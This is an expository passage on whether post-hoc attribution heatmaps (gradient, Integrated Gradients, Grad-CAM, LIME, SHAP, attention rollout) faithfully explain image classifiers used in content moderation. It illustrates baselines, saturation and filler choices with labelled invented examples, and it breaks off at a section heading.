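# Whether Post-Hoc Attribution Methods Stay Faithful on Deployed Image Classifiers

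## Image classifiers in service and the heatmaps used to explain them

Post-hoc attribution methods are used to explain the output of a trained machine-learning model. For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, the explanation is a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of a picture that, according to the method, drove the result. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are among the best known methods. Researchers developed these methods largely on public collections of labelled photographs. Classifiers that screen website uploads run under different conditions, so heatmaps that described a classifier well in the laboratory may be less accurate there.

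Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a swimmer on a beach, with a website's logo in the corner. The hosting service's classifier for explicit images gives it a score of 0.91. The service hides any picture that scores 0.80 or above and sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees the picture next to a heatmap in which the swimmer's torso is red and everything else, including the logo, is blue. What can the reviewer conclude from the heatmap?

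The heatmap doesn't establish that the bare skin produced the score, although that may be correct. The program that drew the heatmap computes something different from what the classifier computes.

### From pixels to a decision

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the usual 8-bit format, described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), each entry in the grid, called a pixel, holds a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such values at every position, for red, green and blue. If the beach photograph is 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, the classifier takes in 2.4 million numbers, none of which is labelled "torso" or "logo".

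The classifier maps an image's pixel values to a score. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs on labelled examples are close to the labels. The classifier can learn to use anything in the pixels that predicts the label. If many of the explicit pictures in the training data came from one website, that website's logo predicts the label "explicit" rather well, and nothing in the training procedure identifies the logo as irrelevant. A shortcut is a cue like this, which predicts the label in training but is not what the label is about.

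The 0.91 itself needs some care. Classifiers of this sort commonly compute a raw score $z$, which can be any number, and then squash it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0.91 corresponds to a raw score $z$ of about 2.31, and the threshold of 0.80 to about 1.39. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, takes the raw score as the quantity to explain when a model has several classes, so a heatmap may well account for the 2.31 and not the 0.91. The 0.91 cannot be read as a 91% probability that a picture is explicit unless someone has compared scores with outcomes and found that they match.

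The threshold determines which action the service takes for a given score. It is part of the service's policy, and the service can change it without changing the classifier. With a threshold of 0.95, the beach photograph would have stayed online. The actions taken above and below the threshold also vary. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes two arrangements. Content that users have reported is filtered automatically if its predicted probability of harm is high enough, and otherwise goes to human moderators. For the much larger stream of new content, the model instead predicts the probability that an item is harmless, and items that score high enough skip inspection.

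### How a heatmap gets attached to a score

The classifier returns a number and no reasons. One remedy is to build models whose workings people can read directly. A post-hoc method leaves the model alone: a separate procedure runs on the finished classifier and changes nothing in it. (Models that are readable by design don't escape the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language models whose argument carries over to images, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody still has to verify.)

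A service would understandably prefer a post-hoc method because it already has a classifier, perhaps one it bought, and producing a heatmap requires no retraining. But the heatmap comes from a second computation, so the classifier would still have returned 0.91 if nobody had requested a heatmap or if the heatmap had highlighted the sky.

Sarpong and Commey put the user's question as which features mattered, and by how much. The answer is a list with one number per feature,

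$$\phi(f, x) = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$$

where $f$ is the model's score for one class, $x$ is the picture and $d$ is the number of features. The list is local, meaning that it concerns this one picture and makes no general statement about the classifier. Laid over the photograph as colours, it is an attribution map, the technical name for the heatmap.

Changing one pixel in 800,000 rarely changes the score, and testing pixels in combination takes far too long. Some methods therefore first divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and give each patch one number. The beach photograph might be divided into about fifty patches, most covering sky or sand and a few covering the swimmer. If a white logo falls in the same patch as a pale bit of cloud, a map built on those patches cannot give them separate numbers.

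Software commonly rescales each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour. The red torso therefore shows that the torso had the highest value in this map, but not how much of the 0.91 it contributed.

The assumptions behind the map are harder to spot in the finished picture, and the reviewer in the beach case has only its colours to go on. A pixel can't be missing from a photograph, so a method that measures what the torso contributed needs something to compare it with, such as a black or blurred patch. This reference input is called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves choices of this kind, and that anyone who reports a heatmap should report them too.

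### A map can look right and be wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two easily confused properties of explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammography classifiers, describes faithfulness for images more plainly as whether a map marks the pixels the classifier uses.

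The beach heatmap is plausible because it highlights the torso, where a person would look for explicit content. Whether it is faithful depends on facts about the classifier that the heatmap doesn't show. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an engineer paints sand over the torso, runs the classifier again and gets 0.89. She then restores the torso and paints over the logo instead, and the score falls to 0.40. In that case the logo raised the score, and the heatmap highlighted the wrong region. If the two results were swapped, the same heatmap would have highlighted the right region.

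Removal means replacing part of a picture with filler to see how the classifier's output changes. The classifier may also respond to the filler itself, such as a sand-coloured rectangle, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, this kind of test provides evidence about whether a heatmap is faithful to the classifier, while looking at the heatmap again does not.

A classifier may also rely on both the torso and the logo. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) raises this possibility for medical images, where a classifier may use both the lesion and things outside it. A heatmap confined to the lesion matches the region a person outlined, but that match doesn't show that the output depends on the region. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires an explanation to identify all the regions that substantially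 influence the output, and no others. A heatmap can therefore fail by marking a torso that made no difference or by omitting a logo that did. The omission is probably harder for a reviewer to catch, because everything the heatmap does mark is correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that even a careful reviewer could not tell a faithful map from an unfaithful one by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They say that human judgement measures plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation is faithful.

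Even a heatmap that improves people's decisions may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a rigged explainer, which highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier worked, but users would soon make better decisions with them than without them, because highlighted punctuation would make them suspect an error.

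The reviewer can still look at the beach photograph and decide whether it breaks the rule on explicit images. The heatmap bears on why the classifier scored the photograph so high, which matters for deciding how much weight to give the 0.91 and how to treat later holiday pictures with the same logo. From the heatmap alone, the reviewer can conclude only that one particular procedure gave the torso its highest number.

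### Where the classifier sits in a moderation pipeline

A classifier is one stage in a moderation pipeline. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, gives a simplified outline of the process in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which it drew up after discussions with six providers, including Facebook and YouTube. When a user uploads an item, automated systems compare it with databases of known prohibited material and block it if they find a match. Otherwise it goes online, typically within seconds. Classifiers may then flag it, or users may report it, and it joins a queue for human moderators, which software commonly sorts to limit harm. Moderators remove items that break the rules. The uploader may face a penalty, such as a temporary ban on posting, and can typically appeal. The order varies between services. Classifiers may run before publication, and on some services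 they remove items without human review, which is common for spam. The classifier's confidence can determine whether a person reviews an item. The retail system described in *Image Matters* (2019) removed product pictures automatically when the classifier was confident and sent doubtful ones to manual review.

Database matching and classification are different operations, though people often call both "AI". *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) distinguishes checking whether two files show the same image from deciding which category a file belongs to. Matching relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so a watermark is enough to defeat it. A perceptual hash is based on features such as corners and shapes, so a resized or lightly edited copy gets nearly the same fingerprint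 as the original. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* stresses that this method compares the images themselves, not what they depict.

Hash matching will normally miss a newly taken beach photograph, however explicit, because the database has no original to match it to, so scoring the photograph requires a classifier. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique of scanning on users' own devices, makes the same distinction: a trained model can detect new images of the type it was trained on, while perceptual hashing finds only near-copies. Both methods produce false positives. Hash matching is still used alongside classifiers, and Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse recommends that certain providers use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent.

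A hash match is easier to explain than a classifier's score. The match means that the upload resembles a particular entry, and anyone who holds the original image can compare the two, though the service itself may hold only the fingerprints. A classifier's score of 0.91 doesn't refer to any particular image, and heatmaps are one attempt to explain why the classifier gave that score.

### Service compared with a benchmark

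A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled pictures on which researchers compare methods, whereas uploads mostly arrive without labels and keep changing. For *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023) interviewed platforms and vendors on behalf of Ofcom. They found that large platforms often draw training data from a filtered part of the live stream and have moderators label samples of it. Some platforms also think that what counts as a violation keeps changing. The pictures a classifier meets in service can therefore differ from those it was trained or tested on, which is called distribution shift, and the rule it is supposed to apply can change as well. Winder and colleagues point out that routine deletion of old data can leave an investigator with nothing to trace a complaint back to, so an engineer who suspected the logo might find that the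 training pictures no longer exist.

Benchmark and deployed models also differ in how much access their users have. A researcher can usually read a benchmark model's weights. Smaller platforms, according to Winder and colleagues, are less likely to build models and often use third parties. A service that rents its classifier may see only the images it submits and the scores it gets back. It then can't use attribution methods that need access to the inside of the network, and is limited to methods that alter the image and query the model again.

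An attribution map explains a classifier's score, but the uploader is affected by the decision to hide the picture or leave it online. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a map correctly divides the 0.91 against a baseline that scores 0: the torso supplies 0.50, the logo 0.15 and everything else 0.26. The map rightly shows the torso brightest. Without the logo, if the contributions simply add up, the score would be 0.76, which is under the threshold, and the picture would stay online. Removing the logo therefore changes the decision, even though the map accurately shows it as only a faint patch in the corner. In practice the score may also be only one of several inputs to the decision. The platforms that Winder and colleagues interviewed mostly ran content through many systems that attach tags to it, then used a further set of rules to send the item for review or block it, so a heatmap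 for one classifier leaves out the other systems and the rules.

When a deployed image classifier makes a mistake, someone loses a holiday photograph and perhaps the right to post for a while, or an explicit picture stays up in front of people who did not want to see it. As Ofcom notes, providers have to choose what rates of these two errors to accept. Lowering one may raise the other. An unfaithful heatmap can make a wrong removal harder to undo. If it leads a reviewer to believe that bare skin produced the score of 0.91 when the logo did, the reviewer may uphold the removal and give the uploader a false reason for it. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and on the explanation that comes with it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for someone in that position.

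## How attribution methods compute importance and what each assumes

Attribution methods compute heatmaps in different ways. Some measure how the classifier's score responds to tiny changes in the pixels. Others cover parts of the image and run the classifier again. These methods can produce different heatmaps for the same image even when each is implemented correctly.

A made-up classifier with only two inputs makes the differences easy to follow. Let $s$ be the strength of the skin cue and $w$ the strength of the logo, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and let the score be

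$$f(s,w) = 1-(1-s)(1-w) = s + w - sw$$

The score is 0 when both cues are absent and 1 when at least one is fully present. The beach photograph has both ($s = w = 1$), so its score is 1. How much of that 1 is due to the logo?

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the easy case of a linear score, where each pixel's brightness is multiplied by a fixed weight and the products are added up. The size of a pixel's weight then shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given picture $x^0$ a linear function approximates it:

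$$f(x) \approx f(x^0) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x^0_i)$$

The derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is a slope. It gives the rate at which the score changes as pixel value $i$ rises and everything else stays put. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Backpropagation, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the network, so the 2.4 million slopes for the beach photograph take about as long as one. Each position has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest after dropping the signs:

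$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|$$

Without the signs, a pixel that would raise the score if it brightened looks the same as one that would lower it.

According to Simonyan and colleagues, the map shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. To read it as a map of importance, one has to assume that the local slope represents importance. The two-cue classifier breaks that assumption. Its slopes are

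$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s} = 1-w, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} = 1-s$$

and at $s = w = 1$ both are 0. The score has reached its ceiling, where a slight fading of either cue makes no difference.

This is called saturation, and it can happen with a single cue. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Raising the input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. A gradient map would therefore show the input as almost irrelevant, even though it is responsible for nearly the whole score.

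In this example, the map looks the same whether it shows the slope of the final 0.91 or of the raw score, once software has rescaled the colours. The slope of the final 0.91 is the slope of the raw score multiplied by $0.91 \times 0.09$, or about 0.08, and this factor is the same for every pixel.

### Integrated Gradients

If the slope at the photograph itself is uninformative, one can collect slopes on the way there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline $x'$ and move in a straight line to the picture $x$. With a black baseline the images along the line are dimmed copies of the photograph. At $\alpha = 0.3$, for instance, every pixel has 30% of its brightness. Integrated Gradients gives pixel value $i$ the attribution

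$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the pixel's average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the pixel has travelled. In practice a program takes $m$ evenly spaced images and adds up:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

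Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. A highly non-linear translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

They also give users a way to check the number of steps. By the chain rule, the score's rate of change along the line is $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and integrating that from one end to the other gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

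The attributions should add up to the difference between the two scores, a property called completeness. If they don't, the computation used too few steps. Completeness is also a premise of an impossibility theorem in the next section.

For the two-cue classifier with baseline $(0,0)$, the line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope for skin along this line is $1-\alpha$, which averages 0.5. The skin cue changes by 1, so its attribution is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. The logo also gets 0.5.

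Unlike the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients can produce differently shaped maps for the raw score and the final score. The ratio between the two scores' gradients varies from one dimmed copy of the image to the next, so the final score's map gives more weight to the copies near which the classifier's prediction changes.

The choice of baseline matters more. With a black baseline, a black pixel in the image matches its baseline value, so $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and its attribution is exactly 0, however steep the slopes are.

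Suppose the logo consists of black letters on a white panel, and a classifier measures the contrast between them as $f = b - l$, where $b$ is the brightness of the panel and $l$ that of the letters, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The logo has $b = 1$ and $l = 0$, so it scores 1. Black and white baselines both score 0. With the black baseline, the panel gets $(1-0)\times 1 = 1$ and the letters get $(0-0)\times(-1) = 0$. With the white baseline, the panel gets $(1-1)\times 1 = 0$ and the letters get $(0-1)\times(-1) = 1$. Changing the baseline moves all the credit from the panel to the letters, even though the classifier, the picture and the total stay the same. With a mid-grey baseline, each part gets 0.5, but any mid-grey pixel elsewhere in the picture would get nothing.

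Integrated Gradients therefore assumes that the baseline represents an absence of content. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline scores near zero and carries no signal, and they regard black as a natural choice for object recognition. They concede that an image of pure noise would also work, and that black may simply give cleaner visualisations. Black is an awkward baseline for a moderation classifier because it can be part of the content, as in black swimwear, night scenes and censor bars. Sarpong and Commey report work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which a zero baseline and an average-image baseline could give most features attributions of opposite sign. Averaging the result over many baselines drawn from real pictures avoids overlooking any single colour, but takes more computation.

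The straight-line path is also a choice. Every smooth path from the same baseline gives the same total attribution but may divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four other sets of conditions, each satisfied only by Integrated Gradients within a given class of methods.

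### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and colours, and later ones respond to parts of objects. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compute the gradient back only to the last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. They reason that this layer offers the best compromise between recognising things and locating them.

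For a class $c$ with raw score $y^c$, the method first computes the slope of the score with respect to every cell of feature map $A^k$ and averages the slopes over the map's $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The average $\alpha^c_k$ is the map's weight. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

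$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

The result is a very small picture, measuring 14 by 14 cells in two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, VGG and AlexNet. If the software shrinks the whole beach photograph to fit such a network, each cell covers an area about 71 pixels wide and 57 high, so a small corner logo may fill less than one cell. The software then stretches the grid over the photograph, blending the values of neighbouring cells. This blending gives the red patch that the reviewer sees its soft outline, but the patch cannot show detail finer than the grid.

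Stretching the map back over the photograph assumes that each cell describes the part underneath it. This is only roughly true, because by the last layer a cell has taken in information from a much wider area. A cell over the swimmer's shoulder may be responding partly to something beside her.

Averaging the slopes can also hide an effect. For example, a feature map might have the value 5 at both the torso and the logo, while the class score has slope +1 at the torso and −1 at the logo. The slopes average to a weight of 0, so the feature map drops out even though the score depends on both places. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging and multiplies slopes and values cell by cell.

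Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because they wanted only evidence for the class. Without that step, their maps sometimes highlighted other things too. As a result, regions that lowered the score and regions that had no effect on it both appear blue. They also found that in very deep networks, the maps became much less specific to the class when computed from progressively earlier layers, so the choice of layer affects what the map shows.

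Saturation also affects Grad-CAM. If one feature map represented the skin cue, another represented the logo, and the rest of the network computed the two-cue function, both maps would get a weight of 0 and the heatmap would be blank.

### Covering patches, and LIME

Removal needs only the classifier's scores. Zeiler and Fergus used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find which parts of a scene mattered to the classification. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the picture with patch $p$ covered, the attribution is

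$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$$

In the two-cue classifier, removing the skin leaves $f(0,1) = 1$ and removing the logo leaves $f(1,0) = 1$, so both differences from the original output are 0. The gradient also gave two zeros, but here each cue was removed completely. The differences are 0 because either cue alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

Covering several patches at once gets round this. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides the picture into superpixels and describes any altered copy of it by a row of digits $z$, with 1 for each patch left alone and 0 for each patch greyed out. The program draws many such rows at random, builds the corresponding pictures and records the classifier's score for each. It then fits a linear formula to the scores,

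$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

where $M$ is the number of patches and the coefficients $\phi_i$ become the heatmap. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f(z)$ is the score of the altered picture and $D(z)$ is its distance from the original. Heavily altered pictures count for less, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly their influence falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega$ limits the number of patches that can have a nonzero coefficient. Ribeiro and colleagues set the limit at ten for the photographs they show.

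The method assumes that a linear model fits nearby. For the two-cue classifier there are only four possible copies, with scores 0, 1, 1 and 1, and no linear formula fits them all. If the four have equal weight and there is no penalty, the best fit gives each cue a coefficient of 0.5 and has an intercept of 0.25, so it predicts a score of 1.25 for the photograph itself. If a copy that lacks one cue instead has a quarter of the original's weight, and a copy that lacks both has a sixteenth, the coefficients fall to 0.2 each. They approach 0 as the neighbourhood narrows further. The importance assigned to each cue therefore depends on the neighbourhood's width, a setting that few readers of a heatmap ever hear about.

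Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the picture. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the sampled copies and showing the result to the user. This adds little computation, because the program already has everything it needs. They also note that no set of patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture.

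Random sampling also adds variation, since two runs on the same photograph use different altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty in fitting LIME explanations is too important to overlook. Using more samples reduces the uncertainty from sampling but takes longer. In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, a large image network of that period.

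### SHAP on superpixels

LIME's weights $\pi(z)$ are a rule of thumb. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and several other methods produce a formula of the form $g(z)$ above, and looked for principles that would determine its coefficients. They found that only one set of coefficients meets three conditions: the formula must match the classifier exactly on the original picture, a patch already missing from the picture must get zero attribution, and a patch's attribution must not fall if the classifier changes so that the patch adds at least as much as before in every combination with other patches.

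Those coefficients are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. Here the patches are the members and the classifier's score is what they earn. Write $v(S)$ for the score when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible. With $N$ the set of all $M$ patches, patch $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

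The bracket is the change in score when patch $i$ is added to the patches in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly those patches come before $i$. If the patches of a fully covered photograph are uncovered one by one in random order, the Shapley value of a patch is the average change in score when it appears.

In the two-cue classifier, the cues can be added in only two orders. Adding the skin first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the logo then adds nothing. Adding the logo first reverses these contributions, so each cue's average contribution is 0.5.

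With fifty patches, the formula calls for the scores of $2^{50}$ different pictures, more than a thousand million million. At a thousand pictures a second that would take about 35,000 years. Programs therefore sample. They draw $m$ random orderings and average the jumps they observe:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\big[v(P_i^r\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^r)\big]$$

$P_i^r$ is the set of patches that come before patch $i$ in ordering $r$. Each ordering yields one jump for every patch. A hundred orderings of fifty patches take just under 5,000 runs of the classifier, since the fully covered and fully visible pictures each need scoring only once. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orderings.

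Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets to the same values through LIME's regression. It drops the penalty and replaces LIME's weights with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of visible patches. The weight is infinite for the fully covered and the fully visible picture, which forces the formula to match the classifier at both ends. Between the ends, the almost-covered and almost-complete pictures carry the most weight. With fifty patches, all the pictures that show a single patch together weigh 1, while the vastly larger group that shows twenty-five weighs about 0.08. Lundberg and Lee report that this reaches similar accuracy with fewer runs than sampling orderings does.

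### Two zeros and two halves

Four attribution methods, all computed correctly, give different results for the same photograph and two-cue classifier. The gradient and single removal assign 0 to each cue, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline assign 0.5 to each.

The gradient's zeros are correct if the question is whether a slightly fainter logo would have changed the score. The zeros from removal are correct if the uploader wants to know whether cropping out the logo would have saved the picture, which it wouldn't have, because the skin alone was enough. The halves are correct if the goal is to divide the rise from 0 to 1 between two cues with identical roles.

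Readers can draw wrong conclusions when they use an attribution to answer a different question from the one the method addresses. An engineer looking for shortcuts would be wrong to conclude from an attribution of zero for the logo that the classifier ignores it, because $f(0,1) = 1$ means that an empty beach with the logo in the corner would get the top score. Removing the logo from the original image would leave the score at 1, although an uploader who sees an attribution of 0.5 for the logo might expect the score to halve.

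The choice of baseline also affects what the attribution measures. Suppose the engineer uses as the baseline another picture from the same website that has the logo but no skin. This baseline, $(0,1)$, already scores 1, so Integrated Gradients gives both features 0 because there is no increase in score to divide between them. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, each input gets ½, but with $(1,0)$, the second input gets all the credit.

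Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to $(1, 3)$. Along that line $x_1$ is the smaller input, so only its changes affect the score, and it receives the full attribution of 1. Shapley values switch each input from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump and average over both orders. Whichever input is switched second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective."

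### What goes where the patch was

Removing a cue from the two-cue classifier means setting it to 0, but removing part of a photograph requires choosing what to put in its place. That choice is implicit in $v(S)$ in the SHAP formula. Lundberg and Lee's proof that the coefficients are unique takes the filling procedure as given, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

Their own definition of $v(S)$ is an average: the expected score over all pictures that agree with the visible patches. Since nobody can compute that for photographs, they describe two simplifications:

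$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \;\approx\; f\big(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\big)$$

$X$ is a random picture, $x_S$ is the visible part of the beach photograph and $\bar S$ is the hidden part. In the first expression, the space under the swimmer's visible head would usually contain another torso. The second assumes the patches are independent and fills the space from unrelated pictures, so a car door may appear under the head. The third also assumes the classifier is linear, and fills the space once with the average of the training pictures, which is close to plain grey. Many programs use an even simpler fill. Ribeiro and colleagues describe greyed-out patches, while Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as using the average of neighbouring pixels.

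The table below shows how much this can matter for the beach photograph, which scores 0.91, when only the torso and the logo are removed or restored. All the rows are invented. The first extends the sand-painting experiment from the previous section, using a realistic inpainting program to do the painting. In the others, a blurred torso is still a skin-coloured shape, and the classifier has learned that flat grey blocks tend to be censor bars.

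| Filler | Score, torso hidden | Score, logo hidden | Score, both hidden | Shapley value of torso | Shapley value of logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainted sand | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Blur | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Flat grey | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

With inpainted sand, the torso's share is $\tfrac12[(0.40-0.10)+(0.91-0.89)] = 0.16$. Each row adds up to 0.91 minus the score with both patches hidden, so every row satisfies completeness. Blur halves the torso's share because the "removed" torso is still partly visible. Flat grey makes the share negative, so a heatmap would mark the torso as evidence that the picture is harmless, even though the negative value comes from the classifier's reaction to the grey block.

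SHAP on superpixels assumes that the classifier's scores on the filled-in images are meaningful. Inpainting comes closest to meeting this assumption because its images look real. Sarpong and Commey describe a related method by Chang and colleagues that fills the gaps with a generative model for this reason. But the heatmap then also depends on what the second model tends to generate. If the inpainting model was trained on many beach pictures, it may replace one torso with another. The score will then barely change, and SHAP will assign the torso almost no importance even though the classifier relies on skin.

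Researchers disagree on which kind of average is right, and Sarpong and Commey set out the two positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour setting the hidden features to other values regardless of what is visible, because the conditional average confuses association with cause. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that this tests the model on inputs that never occur. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on a logo has a strong reason to prefer the first position. A visible head makes a torso likely, so the strict conditional average credits the head with the torso's effect even if the classifier ignores heads. But the objection still applies if the engineer's program replaces the torso with grey. The choice of filler also affects tests that score heatmaps by removing pixels.

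### Attention rollout in vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into square tiles instead of sliding filters across it. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tests models that use tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token, and adds one extra token to collect the information for the final classification. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, and a matrix of attention weights sets how much it takes from each.

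Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced for language models, traces these weights from the last layer back to the tiles. A layer has several attention matrices working side by side, and the vision version in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) first averages them into $\bar A^{(\ell)}$. It then mixes the average half and half with the identity matrix $I$ and multiplies through all $L$ layers:

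$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots \hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each token's own content forward unchanged. The extra token's row of $R$ holds one number per tile, and software stretches these numbers over the photograph, much as with Grad-CAM.

The multiplication assumes that tokens mix linearly in proportion to the attention weights, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) states. Real layers also transform the tokens in ways that $R$ leaves out. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of how attention spreads, not as an account of what happens to the network's internal states.

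*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* points out that rollout also isn't specific to a class, which matters for moderation. A classifier that chooses between "explicit" and "harmless" has one rollout map for both, so a torso that is bright on the map may have pushed the "explicit" score up or down. A service with a transformer could instead use Integrated Gradients or an adapted Grad-CAM, both of which Wu and colleagues also ran on their transformer.

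### The methods side by side

The table shows the number of calls for one image and one class. A forward pass computes the class score, and a backward pass computes its gradient. A later section covers what these calls cost a platform with millions of uploads.

| Method | Access needed | Model calls per image | Choices left to the user | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slopes from inside the network | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Whether to keep signs; how to merge colours | The local slope represents importance |
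| Integrated Gradients | Slopes from inside the network | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Baseline; path; number of steps; raw or final score | The baseline means "nothing there" |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their slopes | 1 forward and 1 partial backward pass | Layer; way of enlarging the map | Coarse feature maps can stretch back to pixels |
| Single removal | Scores only | 1 per patch, plus 1 for the original | Patch size; filler | The effect of a patch shows while all the others stay in place |
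| LIME | Scores only | 1 per altered copy | Superpixels; filler; width $\sigma$; number of copies; limit on patches | A linear model fits nearby |
| SHAP on superpixels | Scores only | $2^M$ for exact values; just under 5,000 for 100 orderings of 50 patches | Superpixels; filler; number of samples | The classifier can judge filled-in images sensibly |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | 1 forward pass | How to combine attention matrices; share given to the residual connection | Tokens mix linearly in proportion to attention |

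## What a faithful attribution must tell us and what theorems rule out

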